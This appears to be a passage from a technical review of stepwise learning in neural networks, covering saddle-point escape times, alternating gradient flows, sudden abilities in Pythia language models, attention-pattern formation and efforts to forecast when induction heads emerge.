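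The proof covers only the first step. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the path out of the origin approaches that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden units. This path leads to a saddle of rank one. The proof requires one component to be stronger than all the others.

Two obstacles prevent the same proof from covering the later steps. First, a random start makes it unlikely that the network leaves the origin in an unlucky direction, but the network does not arrive at the next saddle at random. In the example above, if it arrived with a₂ = −b₂, both weights would decay to zero and the network would never leave. Jacot and colleagues note that adding a little noise near each saddle, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does, could solve this. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the rank-one saddle has upward curvature in some directions and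 is flat to high order in others, so the analysis of the origin does not carry over directly.

Their experiments fit the conjecture. When a four-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer learned to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, its loss showed three plateaus. Learning one rank at a time can also help a network generalise. Networks with small starting weights came close to zero test error when completing a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries, while those with large starting weights did about as badly as predicting zero everywhere, or worse.

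### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Bantzis and colleagues found a weaker version of this low-rank pattern in deep ReLU networks. They studied the direction in which the loss falls fastest near the origin for weights of a given total size. In that direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as ℓ^(1/4), so sufficiently deep layers are approximately rank one, though early layers need not be. For eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1, the fastest escape direction with rank-one layers has a speed of 0.414. A three-layer network whose first layer has rank two can escape at 0.5, and wider networks reached this faster direction more often.

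The theorem barely constrains networks of ordinary depth. With the data from the circle example and a speed of 0.5, its bound restricts only layers beyond about the 115,000th. The evidence for practical depths is experimental. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST from small weights, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second became prominent towards the end of training, after another plateau. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the sequence continues, but their theory covers only the first escape.

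### Alternating Gradient Flows

For two-layer networks, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the whole sequence into an algorithm. It treats each hidden unit, or neuron, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. A neuron is dormant while these weights are too small to affect the output, and active afterwards. All neurons start dormant, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

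1. **Alignment.** Each dormant neuron turns its weights towards a direction that maximises its utility, U = E[f(x)·r(x)]. Here f is the neuron's output with its weights scaled to total length one, and r is the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce.
2. **Activation.** The length q of the neuron's weights grows as dq/dt = κU·q^(κ−1), where κ is the number of small weights multiplied together in the neuron's output. The first neuron to reach q = 1 becomes active.
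3. **Cost minimisation.** The active neurons train together until the loss stops falling. This changes the residual, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

The plateaus correspond to the first two steps and the drops to the third. Dormant neurons barely affect the residual, so they develop independently of one another.

A neuron activates when its accumulated utility, the integral of κU over time, reaches a threshold c that depends on its starting length q₀:

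- For κ = 2, c = ln(1/q₀).
- For κ above 2, c = (q₀^−(κ−2) − 1)/(κ − 2).

If the utility stays constant at U*, the activation time is c/(κU*). This gives the same logarithm and power law as for a single escape, with κ as the number of small weights. Unlike in a single escape, the utility can change during the wait, whenever another neuron activates.

#### Two features

Consider a network with output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and target 3x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have variance one. Each neuron sees one input. Its maximum utility is half the size of E[xᵢr], and κ = 2, so its length grows at the rate |E[xᵢr]|. With a starting length of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9. The following table compares uncorrelated inputs with inputs that have a correlation of 0.5, leaving out the short times needed for alignment and for the drops themselves:

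| | Uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of neuron 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Growth rate of neuron 2 before the first drop | 1 | 2.5 |
| Growth rate of neuron 2 after the first drop | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 1 activates | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Neuron 2 activates | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Loss on the successive levels | 5, 0.5, 0 | 6.5, 0.375, 0 |

With correlated inputs, x₂ predicts part of x₁'s contribution, so neuron 2 grows quickly at first. Once neuron 1 has learned that contribution, neuron 2's growth rate falls to 0.75. Neuron 2 still activates earlier than with uncorrelated inputs, because by then it has accumulated 4.9 of the 6.9 it needs.

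Kunin and colleagues proved that, for networks of this kind, the algorithm gives the same saddles and jump times as gradient flow when the starting weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjectured a formula for the sequence that matched their simulations, but there is still no general proof.

#### Modular addition

They also applied the algorithm to addition modulo p, in which the sum returns to zero when it reaches p. The network represents each number as a shifted copy of one fixed list of p values. A Fourier transform splits this list into waves of different frequencies, each with a size A. The hidden units square their inputs, so κ = 3.

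Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron's utility is greatest when its weights form a wave at the frequency with the largest amplitude, A, among those not yet learned. This maximum utility is proportional to A³. If alignment is immediate, a neuron with the same starting weight length therefore takes about eight times as long to activate when the amplitude is half as large. After a group of neurons has learned one frequency, the utility keeps its form but no longer includes that frequency, so the neurons still dormant have the greatest utility at the frequency with the next largest amplitude.

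In the experiment, p was 20 and the list contained three waves, of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, which the network learned in that order. Learning a wave of size A lowers the loss by A²/p, so the three steps account for about 76%, 19% and 5% of the total fall.

This order depends on how the numbers are represented. Many earlier studies used one-hot codes, which are lists of zeros with a single 1. All the nonzero frequencies of such a list have the same size, so size cannot determine which one the network learns first. Differences between the neurons' starting weights probably matter more.

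### Gaps from the data and gaps from the start

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the account to convolutional and attention layers, so a unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. As with the identical hidden units described earlier, training can keep a wide network close to a set of weights on which it behaves like a narrower one. When the network moves from one such set to the next, it behaves as if it had one or a few more units, so it learns simpler solutions first.

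The gaps between steps have two known causes. In linear networks, the data causes them, because components of different strengths grow at different rates. In linear attention with separate query and key weights, and in networks that square their inputs, differences between the units' starting weights can also cause them. The simplest example of this second cause is dv/dt = v², the equation of the cubic saddle in the first section. A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99. By then, a unit that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.08. The 10% difference at the start has become a twelvefold difference, whereas exponential growth at a common rate would have kept the ratio unchanged.

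The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three features. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau after the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect on its plateaus.

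A network can show later plateaus even if it doesn't start near a saddle. When Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large starting weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation, the loss fell immediately and then reached plateaus. The large weights could fit only some of the components, and the others still had to grow from the small perturbation.

### Several features in one step

Rawal and DeWeese found a case where several features leave the first saddle together. Their deep networks have one output, so the average product of target and input is a single vector, of length Γ, and the network's response near the saddle grows along that vector. With several outputs, the average product is a matrix, which can have several components with different strengths.

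When the target is 3x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are uncorrelated, the features arrive at times 2.3 and 6.9 in the network with a separate neuron for each input. In a fully connected two-layer linear network, the vector is (3, 1), so both coefficients grow together in the ratio 3 to 1. Γ is √10, or about 3.16, which makes the wait about 2.2.

For nonlinear features, the proportions also depend on the angles between the features. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, and two features have strengths 1 and 0.5 and directions 60 degrees apart, the network's overlaps with the two features grow in the ratio 1.25 to 1. This is because learning either feature also produces some overlap with the other. Rawal and DeWeese tested such predictions with three features, using the measured growth of one overlap to predict the other two. The predictions closely matched the results across ten random starts.

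The network may not have learned the whole task after the joint escape. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, growth along the vector can remove at most the loss that comes from the target's linear part. Rawal and DeWeese's theory does not cover when the network learns the rest, so further steps remain possible.

### When to expect steps

Visible steps are most likely when the network starts with small weights, or close to the behaviour of a narrower network, and the features have clearly different growth rates. Large random weights usually remove the plateaus. The activation function matters too. A two-layer tanh network with small weights develops rank-one weights early on, but Zhang and colleagues point out that tanh does not keep it close to the behaviour of a one-unit network. Such a network therefore probably does not go from saddle to saddle in general. A network with a single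 output can still learn in steps, as the network with separate neurons shows.

Steps can also arise because one feature makes another learnable. For example, if the inputs are 1 or −1 at random and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, the average product of the target with x₂ is zero, so x₂ has no linear signal. But if a hidden unit squares w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its output contains 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. The signal for w₂ is then proportional to w₁, so learning x₁ speeds up learning x₂.

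Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) based a measure of difficulty on this idea in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*. The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs the network must discover at once, given the best order of learning. The leap is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. They conjectured that with d inputs, training takes time of order d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a million for the first target and a billion for the second. They proved a version of the conjecture for certain targets with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD. In that setting, the network learns the relevant inputs in sequence.

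### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

The total loss of a large network often falls smoothly, even if the network learns each feature abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. In their model, if these frequencies follow a power law, so does the total loss.

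A linear network with many components gives a simple example. Let component k have strength 1/k, and let all the weights start at 0.001. The network learns component k after about k·ln(1000/√k) units of time, and this lowers the loss by 1/(2k²):

| Component k | Time at which it is half learned | Share of the initial loss left after it | Share of the remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 39% | 61% |
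| 2 | 13 | 24% | 39% |
| 5 | 31 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 58 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 461 | 0.6% | 1% |

The first steps are easy to see, but the later ones are small and overlap. Component k takes about 2.2 × k units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, while successive components are about four to six units apart. From the third component on, each rise lasts longer than the gap to the next. At time 461, more than 50 components are between 10% and 90% learned. The loss then falls almost smoothly, roughly in proportion to 1/t.

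Recent theory derives this behaviour from training itself. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied a two-layer student that learns from a teacher with many hidden units of different strengths. They calculated when the student abruptly learns each teacher unit. When the strengths follow a power law, these abrupt transitions add up to a smooth power law for the total loss. They also derived the exponents of that law for the number of examples, training steps and student units.

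Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always have visible steps. When there are none, their algorithm may not apply, or the total loss may hide many small transitions. We can't tell which is true from the loss curve alone. In the example above, learning component 100 lowers the loss by only 0.006% of its initial value, but a test of that component alone would show a long wait followed by a clear rise.

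## Do sudden abilities in language models come from such waits?

A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, so a plateau for one ability shows up only in a test of that ability. Researchers have run such tests on copies of models saved during training, and some abilities do appear suddenly after a long wait. The theory so far suggests an explanation in three steps:

1. The ability needs a particular attention pattern.
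2. Early in training, only a weak gradient pushes attention towards that pattern.
3. The ability therefore appears late and abruptly.

Experiments give good evidence that missing attention patterns hold back some simple abilities. The evidence that a weak gradient causes the delay is less direct and comes mostly from small artificial tasks.

### When abilities appear in Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tried to find when four abilities appear. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The models they used had 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, each starting from different random weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step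 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token:

- **Copying.** The prompt gives a string of numbers, then repeats it without the last number.
- **In-context repetition.** The prompt contains a word made of two tokens and later repeats the first of them.
- **Pattern completion.** The prompt is a numbered list, and the model has to give the next number.
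- **Indirect object identification.** The prompt mentions two people, and the model has to name the one who receives something.

Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as having the ability if the correct token was its most likely prediction at the last checkpoint. They then searched for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was its top prediction. For this search, they assumed that a model keeps the ability once it gains it, and they confirmed that this held.

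Models of the same size learned the same task at very different times. Larger models learned earlier on average and succeeded more often. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. In one of the largest models, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. The jump happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, about 0.7% of the run apart.

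Prompts that test the same ability also give different dates for when it appears. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at another. A single prompt therefore gives only a rough date for the ability.

### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

To find out what changed during the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint with the ability to the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded the attention weights of one head. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, replacing that head's attention weights with the recorded ones and leaving everything else unchanged. The rise in the probability of the correct token measured how much the later model's attention pattern helped.

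They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 with the largest effect. Replacing the attention of all 16 at once gave the earlier model most of the later model's improvement, and replacing fewer gave less. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy, as in an induction head.

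The model used some of the same heads for different copying prompts. In seven runs of the largest model, an average of 23% of the heads that mattered for either of two prompts mattered for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs, so this is only partial evidence for a common circuit.

The replacement experiment shows that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention pattern. It does not show how long it had been able to, because the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart. Attention and the other layers could have developed together during the long wait before the earlier checkpoint. The biography experiments of Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point, because they supplied the later attention patterns from the start of training and the plateau disappeared.

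Indirect object identification also fits the theory less well than copying does. Before the jump, one of the important heads placed much of its attention on "John", the wrong name, and afterwards it placed most of it on "Mary", the right one. The head therefore started from an uneven pattern, unlike the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, which starts from uniform attention. It may have been near a later saddle, or it may have had to unlearn a pattern that was useful for other text.

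*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay that accompanies the study, calls the Pythia findings observational because nobody changed how the models trained. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. A more complicated ability might need many attention patterns and improve gradually as they form, even if each pattern forms abruptly.

### Changing attention during training

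Gopalani and Hu did change the training of their main network, the one-layer Transformer that adds neighbouring numbers in a list. They multiplied its attention weights at the correct positions by a constant throughout training. Multiplying by 10 made the network learn sooner, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. The toy attention model predicts both effects.

They then froze the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network and trained the remaining layers from a random start, and the plateau disappeared. When they instead supplied the trained feed-forward layer, or the trained embeddings and output layer, the plateau remained. The missing attention pattern was therefore the main obstacle in this task.

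#### What the network does while it waits

During the plateau, the network had already learned the easy part of the task. In the list task, this was the first output, which is copied. When adding two numbers with up to four digits, it was the final carry, which is always 0 or 1.

The other outputs were highly repetitive. After about 50 steps, around 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one. The network's internal vectors for different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They became this similar only after the attention layer, probably because poorly focused attention gives every position much the same mixture of information.

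Repetition is also easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to repeat the first input at every output position, its loss had no noticeable plateau. The bias towards repetition can appear even when the training data isn't repetitive. In a task where neighbouring outputs always differed, the network still produced only a few distinct tokens during the plateau.

In the list task, the outputs became less repetitive and the internal vectors less similar as attention improved, before the loss dropped.

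Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour in language models, but only very early in training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between internal vectors started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The abilities in the Pythia study can appear much later. When Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, none learned to copy. Repetitive output therefore marks the first plateau in language-model training, but not every later wait.

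### Why the right pattern is slow to form

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns so slowly. Baherwani and colleagues studied this with two artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern.

#### Finding a few relevant bits

In the first task, the input is a row of S random bits. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of s specific input bits are 1. These s bits differ between output positions but stay fixed throughout training. Most experiments used S = 16 and s = 3.

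The total loss fell in stages, and each stage came from learning one output bit. In one example, two attention heads became focused on the right three input bits between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, while the loss for the corresponding output bit dropped. Runs with different starting weights learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The task was easiest when very few or nearly all of the bits mattered, and hardest when about half did. With 8 input bits, the network could learn every version. With 16 input bits of which 8 mattered, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions let it learn this version in under 1,000. With 32 input bits, the network could learn almost no versions within 10,000 steps except those where one bit or all of them mattered.

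The accompanying essay suggests that the network searches through the possible attention patterns. There are more ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 than any other number, so the search takes longest for 8 bits.

A weak initial signal would give the same order of difficulty. This can be seen from a short calculation that is not in the paper. A head with uniform attention over the input bits passes on only how many of them are 1. The highest correlation that any function of this number can have with the correct output is 1/√P, where P is the number of ways to choose s bits out of S:

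| Relevant bits out of 16 | Possible choices P | Highest correlation under uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 560 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

When all 16 bits matter, uniform attention is already the right pattern. When only one bit matters, the later layers can explain 1/16 of the variation in the output before attention changes, just as the map in the toy model could explain 1/T. That share is less than 1/10,000 when 8 bits matter.

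The number of patterns to search and the strength of the signal therefore change together, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The calculation gives only a rough ranking because it leaves out how hard it is to learn the right function of the count. But it does show that the results do not require anything like a search, since gradient descent from nearly uniform attention would also be slowest where the number of possible patterns is largest.

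#### Finding neighbouring cells in a long context

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that all change at once. A rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model has to infer from the earlier states which of 256 possible rules is in use. The attention pattern is simple because the model only has to attend to three cells in the previous state.

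The plateau grew longer as the row grew from 4 to 256 cells, and with 512 cells no model made progress within 10,000 steps. This agrees with the toy model, where the wait also grows with the context length. When Baherwani and colleagues again raised the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours usually had little effect on how long the plateau lasted.

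The experiment also changed the amount of gradient noise. Every batch contained the same number of tokens, so longer rows meant fewer sequences per batch. Noise alone cannot explain the plateau, since the runs with corrected attention used the same batches and did not slow down, but the noise could still have made the attention pattern harder to learn.

Neither the Pythia study nor the experiments on these artificial tasks measured an escape rate. Connecting them directly to the theory would require showing that attention grows at the rate set by the gradient or curvature at the start of the wait. So far, that connection exists only in simplified models. For one such model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss controls how long heads take to leave a saddle and specialise, starting with the directions of strongest downward curvature.

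### Could the jump come from the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden improvements come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 59% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

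"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric makes abilities look sudden, using arithmetic problems and four GPT-3 models of different sizes. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. Larger test sets showed that the smaller models, whose accuracy had looked like zero, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest.

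Their study compares models of different sizes, but a metric can distort a training curve in the same way. The Pythia study avoids the problem of long answers by using one-token answers. It counts the ability as present once the correct token becomes the most likely one, which is a threshold. But the jump also appears in that token's probability, which has no threshold.

Measuring an ability by probability could also exaggerate a jump, because softmax turns a steady change in scores into an S-shaped curve. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the jump in the Pythia example. If the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose steadily over the whole run from −10 to 0.4 (a probability of 60%), the rise from 10% to 60% would take about a quarter of the run. In the Pythia example, the whole jump took less than 1% of the run.

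Two other papers found sudden changes in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time during training. These results make it unlikely that the choice of metric explains every jump, but they do not show that attention is the cause.

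A measure of internal progress, such as the share of attention on the correct positions, can improve smoothly during the plateau without contradicting the theory. The metric objection applies only if the model's behaviour on the task also improves smoothly.

### Why the date differs between runs

Random starting weights put each training run at a different distance from the saddle, so some variation in when an ability appears is unavoidable. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, worked out what this means when several attention heads could learn the same feature. They wanted to explain why removing a few heads from a trained language model can improve its performance on some tasks, and for that they had to find out which head learns which feature.

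Their model has one layer with three heads. For each feature, a head has four trainable weights: q for the query, k for the key, v for the value and o for the output. It contributes o·v·tanh(qk) to the coefficient of that feature. When the weights are small, this is close to the product of all four. In units where the signal has strength one, each weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three:

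dq/dt = kvo, and likewise for k, v and o.

This is the case of four small weights in a row, so the escape time of a head is τ/ε², where ε is the initialisation scale and τ is a random number that depends on the relative sizes and signs of the head's starting weights. If the product of these weights is positive, they start growing at once. If it is negative, they first shrink until the smallest one changes sign, which lengthens the escape time.

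A small difference in starting weights can decide which head learns a feature. Suppose all four weights start at 0.012 in one head and at 0.010 in another. On their own, the first head would escape after about 3,500 units of time and the second after 5,000. When the first escapes, the weights of the second have reached only 0.018. The first head then learns the feature, which shrinks the error and leaves almost no signal to make the second head's weights grow.

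Nguyen and colleagues proved that the three escape times are different with probability one, and that each head is equally likely to escape first. They also proved that the leading head keeps the feature for the rest of training, while the corresponding weights in the other heads stay of order ε. The second result holds for full-batch gradient descent with finite steps if the steps and the starting weights are small enough.

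The proof relies on strong simplifications. The features are fixed in advance, each weight matrix is diagonal so that features do not mix, and the data contain no noise. Each query chooses between only two tokens, so the wait comes from small weights rather than from a long context. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

Their result suggests why the time at which an ability appears can vary so widely. At a strict saddle, a different random start usually shifts the wait by an amount of order 1/λ, which is small compared with a very long wait. In this model, by contrast, the random factor τ multiplies the entire wait, so the relative spread stays the same however long the wait is. But language models do not normally start with weights as small as the model's, and the order of the training data and gradient noise can also shift when an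 ability appears. In the Pythia models, several heads contributed to each ability, and no single head took over completely.

A network's starting weights can also determine which of several possible circuits it learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp boundaries between the sets of starting weights that led to different circuits in a simplified Transformer. Two runs that start near such a boundary could learn the same task through different circuits, and possibly at different times.

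### Why more heads may help

If any one of several heads can learn a pattern, the ability can appear as soon as the fastest head has learned it. Suppose each head independently has a 5% chance of learning the pattern by a certain step. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with 8 heads and 96% with 64. With more heads, the ability should therefore appear earlier, and its timing should vary less between runs.

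Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads lowered the final loss in both artificial tasks. They also divided a fixed total width of 128 among different numbers of heads. Even 128 heads of dimension one could learn the task with relevant bits. The same division slowed learning considerably in the cellular automata task, probably because such small heads could not hold enough information about the rule.

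In the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, however, doubling the number of heads lengthened the wait by about 12%. That task requires only one attention pattern, whereas the task with 16 output bits requires a different pattern for each bit. Extra heads may therefore help mainly because different heads can learn different patterns, not because any one pattern becomes easier to find. Comparing the Pythia models cannot settle this, because the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in more than their number of heads.

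More layers do not always help. A one-layer network reliably learned the task with relevant bits, but networks with 8 or 12 layers did not learn it within 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions with directly trained weights instead of attention, learned it about ten times faster than a Transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same local pattern separately at every position. So how long a pattern takes to learn depends on how the architecture represents it.

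### Emergence with model size

"Emergence" often refers, as in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), to abilities that stay near chance in smaller models and improve sharply above some threshold of scale. A curve showing this usually compares separate, finished models, while a curve showing a training plateau follows one model over time. A jump in either curve does not imply a jump in the other.

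Waits of random length can still make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose an ability typically appears at step 200,000 in a small model and at step 100,000 in a larger one. If training always stops at step 143,000, most small models will lack the ability and most larger ones will have it. A comparison with one run per size would then show a sudden jump, even if the typical step changes gradually with size.

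Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that a single training run can be misleading. They trained Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, successes and failures. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

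The models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs first appeared at three layers or two heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Training models smaller than that for longer would probably not have helped.

The researchers found a similar split in a pretrained language model. They replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, with randomly initialized ones and continued its training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Among 80 such runs, some learned to answer in the required format and others stayed near 0% accuracy. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better.

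Baherwani and colleagues argue that larger models succeed more often because they learn the attention patterns earlier and more reliably. This fits the Pythia results, but it probably does not explain every failure in the experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, who trained their addition models until performance on the training distribution had converged. A failed model may therefore have settled on a solution that works only for shorter numbers, rather than needing more time to learn the general one.

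### Grokking

A sudden improvement late in training can also be grokking, in which a network fits a fixed training set but improves on new examples only much later. Its training loss has already fallen by the time the ability appears.

During the plateaus in the artificial tasks, the training loss was still high. Gopalani and Hu drew new examples at every step, so their network could not have memorised a training set first, and its training and test losses were nearly the same throughout. The escape time is how long a network takes to find any solution that fits its training data. Grokking needs a separate explanation, because it involves moving from one such solution to another.

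## Can the date of an ability be predicted?

Because the wait follows power laws, an ability's date might be forecast by measuring the wait on easy versions of the task and extrapolating to the hard one. The forecaster would need to know which attention pattern the ability requires and how often that pattern improves predictions on the training data. They would also need the effective context length, which is the number of tokens that actually compete with the relevant ones, and how fast the wait grows with that length under the optimiser in use.

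Suppose a Transformer takes 5,000 steps to learn to find the relevant token among 64 tokens, and 8,700 steps among 128. Doubling the context multiplied the wait by 1.74, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. For 1,024 tokens, a context 8 times longer, the forecast is 8,700·8^0.8, or about 46,000 steps. If the true exponent is 0.6, the wait will be about 30,000 steps, and if it is 1.0, about 70,000. An error of 0.2 in the exponent changes the forecast by a factor of 8^0.2, or about 1.5.

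Such an error is easy to make. If the second run had taken 10,000 steps, 15% longer, the exponent would have been 1.0 and the forecast 80,000 steps. Using several seeds and a wider range of short contexts reduces the risk. Borrowing an exponent from another setup increases it, because the exponents that Zucchet and colleagues fitted for small Transformers range from 0.29 to 1.07. Over an eightfold extrapolation, forecasts from the two ends of that range differ fivefold.

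### Induction heads in language-model training

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) made the most direct attempt to forecast when an attention circuit forms in ordinary language-model training, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size and context length. To detect induction heads, they gave each checkpoint a random sequence followed by a copy of it. They measured how strongly each head, while processing the copy, attended to the token that had followed the current one in the original sequence. They then fitted three straight segments to the best head's score over training and took the first bend as the date the induction heads emerged.

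With six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters added, they had 35 models and fitted this equation:

steps = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 · context length^0.62).

Model size made no measurable difference. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 2,800 steps, and three runs with different seeds averaged about 3,200. The equation is less accurate for sequences of 2,048 tokens, giving about 1,800 steps when the runs took about 2,900.

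The equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of training steps for models left out of the fit. This is a better test than the correlation of 0.986 that Aoyama and colleagues report between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. That correlation makes the equation look more accurate than it is, because the number of tokens is the number of steps times the tokens per step. Tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so even a rough guess at the steps would give a high correlation.

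The effect of context length is the opposite of what the toy attention model predicts. Making the context eight times longer divides the number of steps by about 3.6 but multiplies the number of tokens by about 2.2. Aoyama and colleagues explain that in ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs of tokens, as well as more distractors. In the regression task, a longer context adds only distractors. They also saw signs that the date moves later again at very long contexts, where the distractors may outweigh the benefits, but they did not test this explanation. The worked forecast above would therefore be wrong for a language model if it used context length only as a measure of difficulty.

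Repetition did not clearly change when induction heads began to form either. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair, the heads strengthened faster once they had begun to form. They also tended to start forming earlier, but this trend was not statistically significant.

#### Will the ability appear at all?

Too little repetition can prevent an induction head from forming. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When recurring tokens made up 10% of the text, induction heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%.

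Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found a similar threshold by mixing passages of repeated tokens into the training text of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Induction appeared in none of 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, it did not appear even with batches eight times as large. The threshold must depend on the setup, since induction heads form on ordinary text in normal pretraining. A power law fitted to successful runs near such a threshold can give a finite date for an ability that will never appear.

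### An earlier head as a warning sign

An equation based on batch size and context length gives the same date for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds, and the models learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. To predict when each run would learn to do this, Howe used the appearance of the first half of the induction circuit as an early sign.

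The warning came when a head in the first layer reached an attention score of 0.10 on the previous token. Copying appeared a median of 975 steps later. Howe used 15 of the runs to set intervals 300 steps wide, which contained the true date in all 15 other runs. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

Howe also checked for false alarms, using models that could not learn induction because they had only one layer or saw no repetition in training. None of these models set off a false alarm in the first language. In a second language, the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition, and all ten models that could not learn induction developed a previous-token head and set off a false alarm. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time removed these false alarms.

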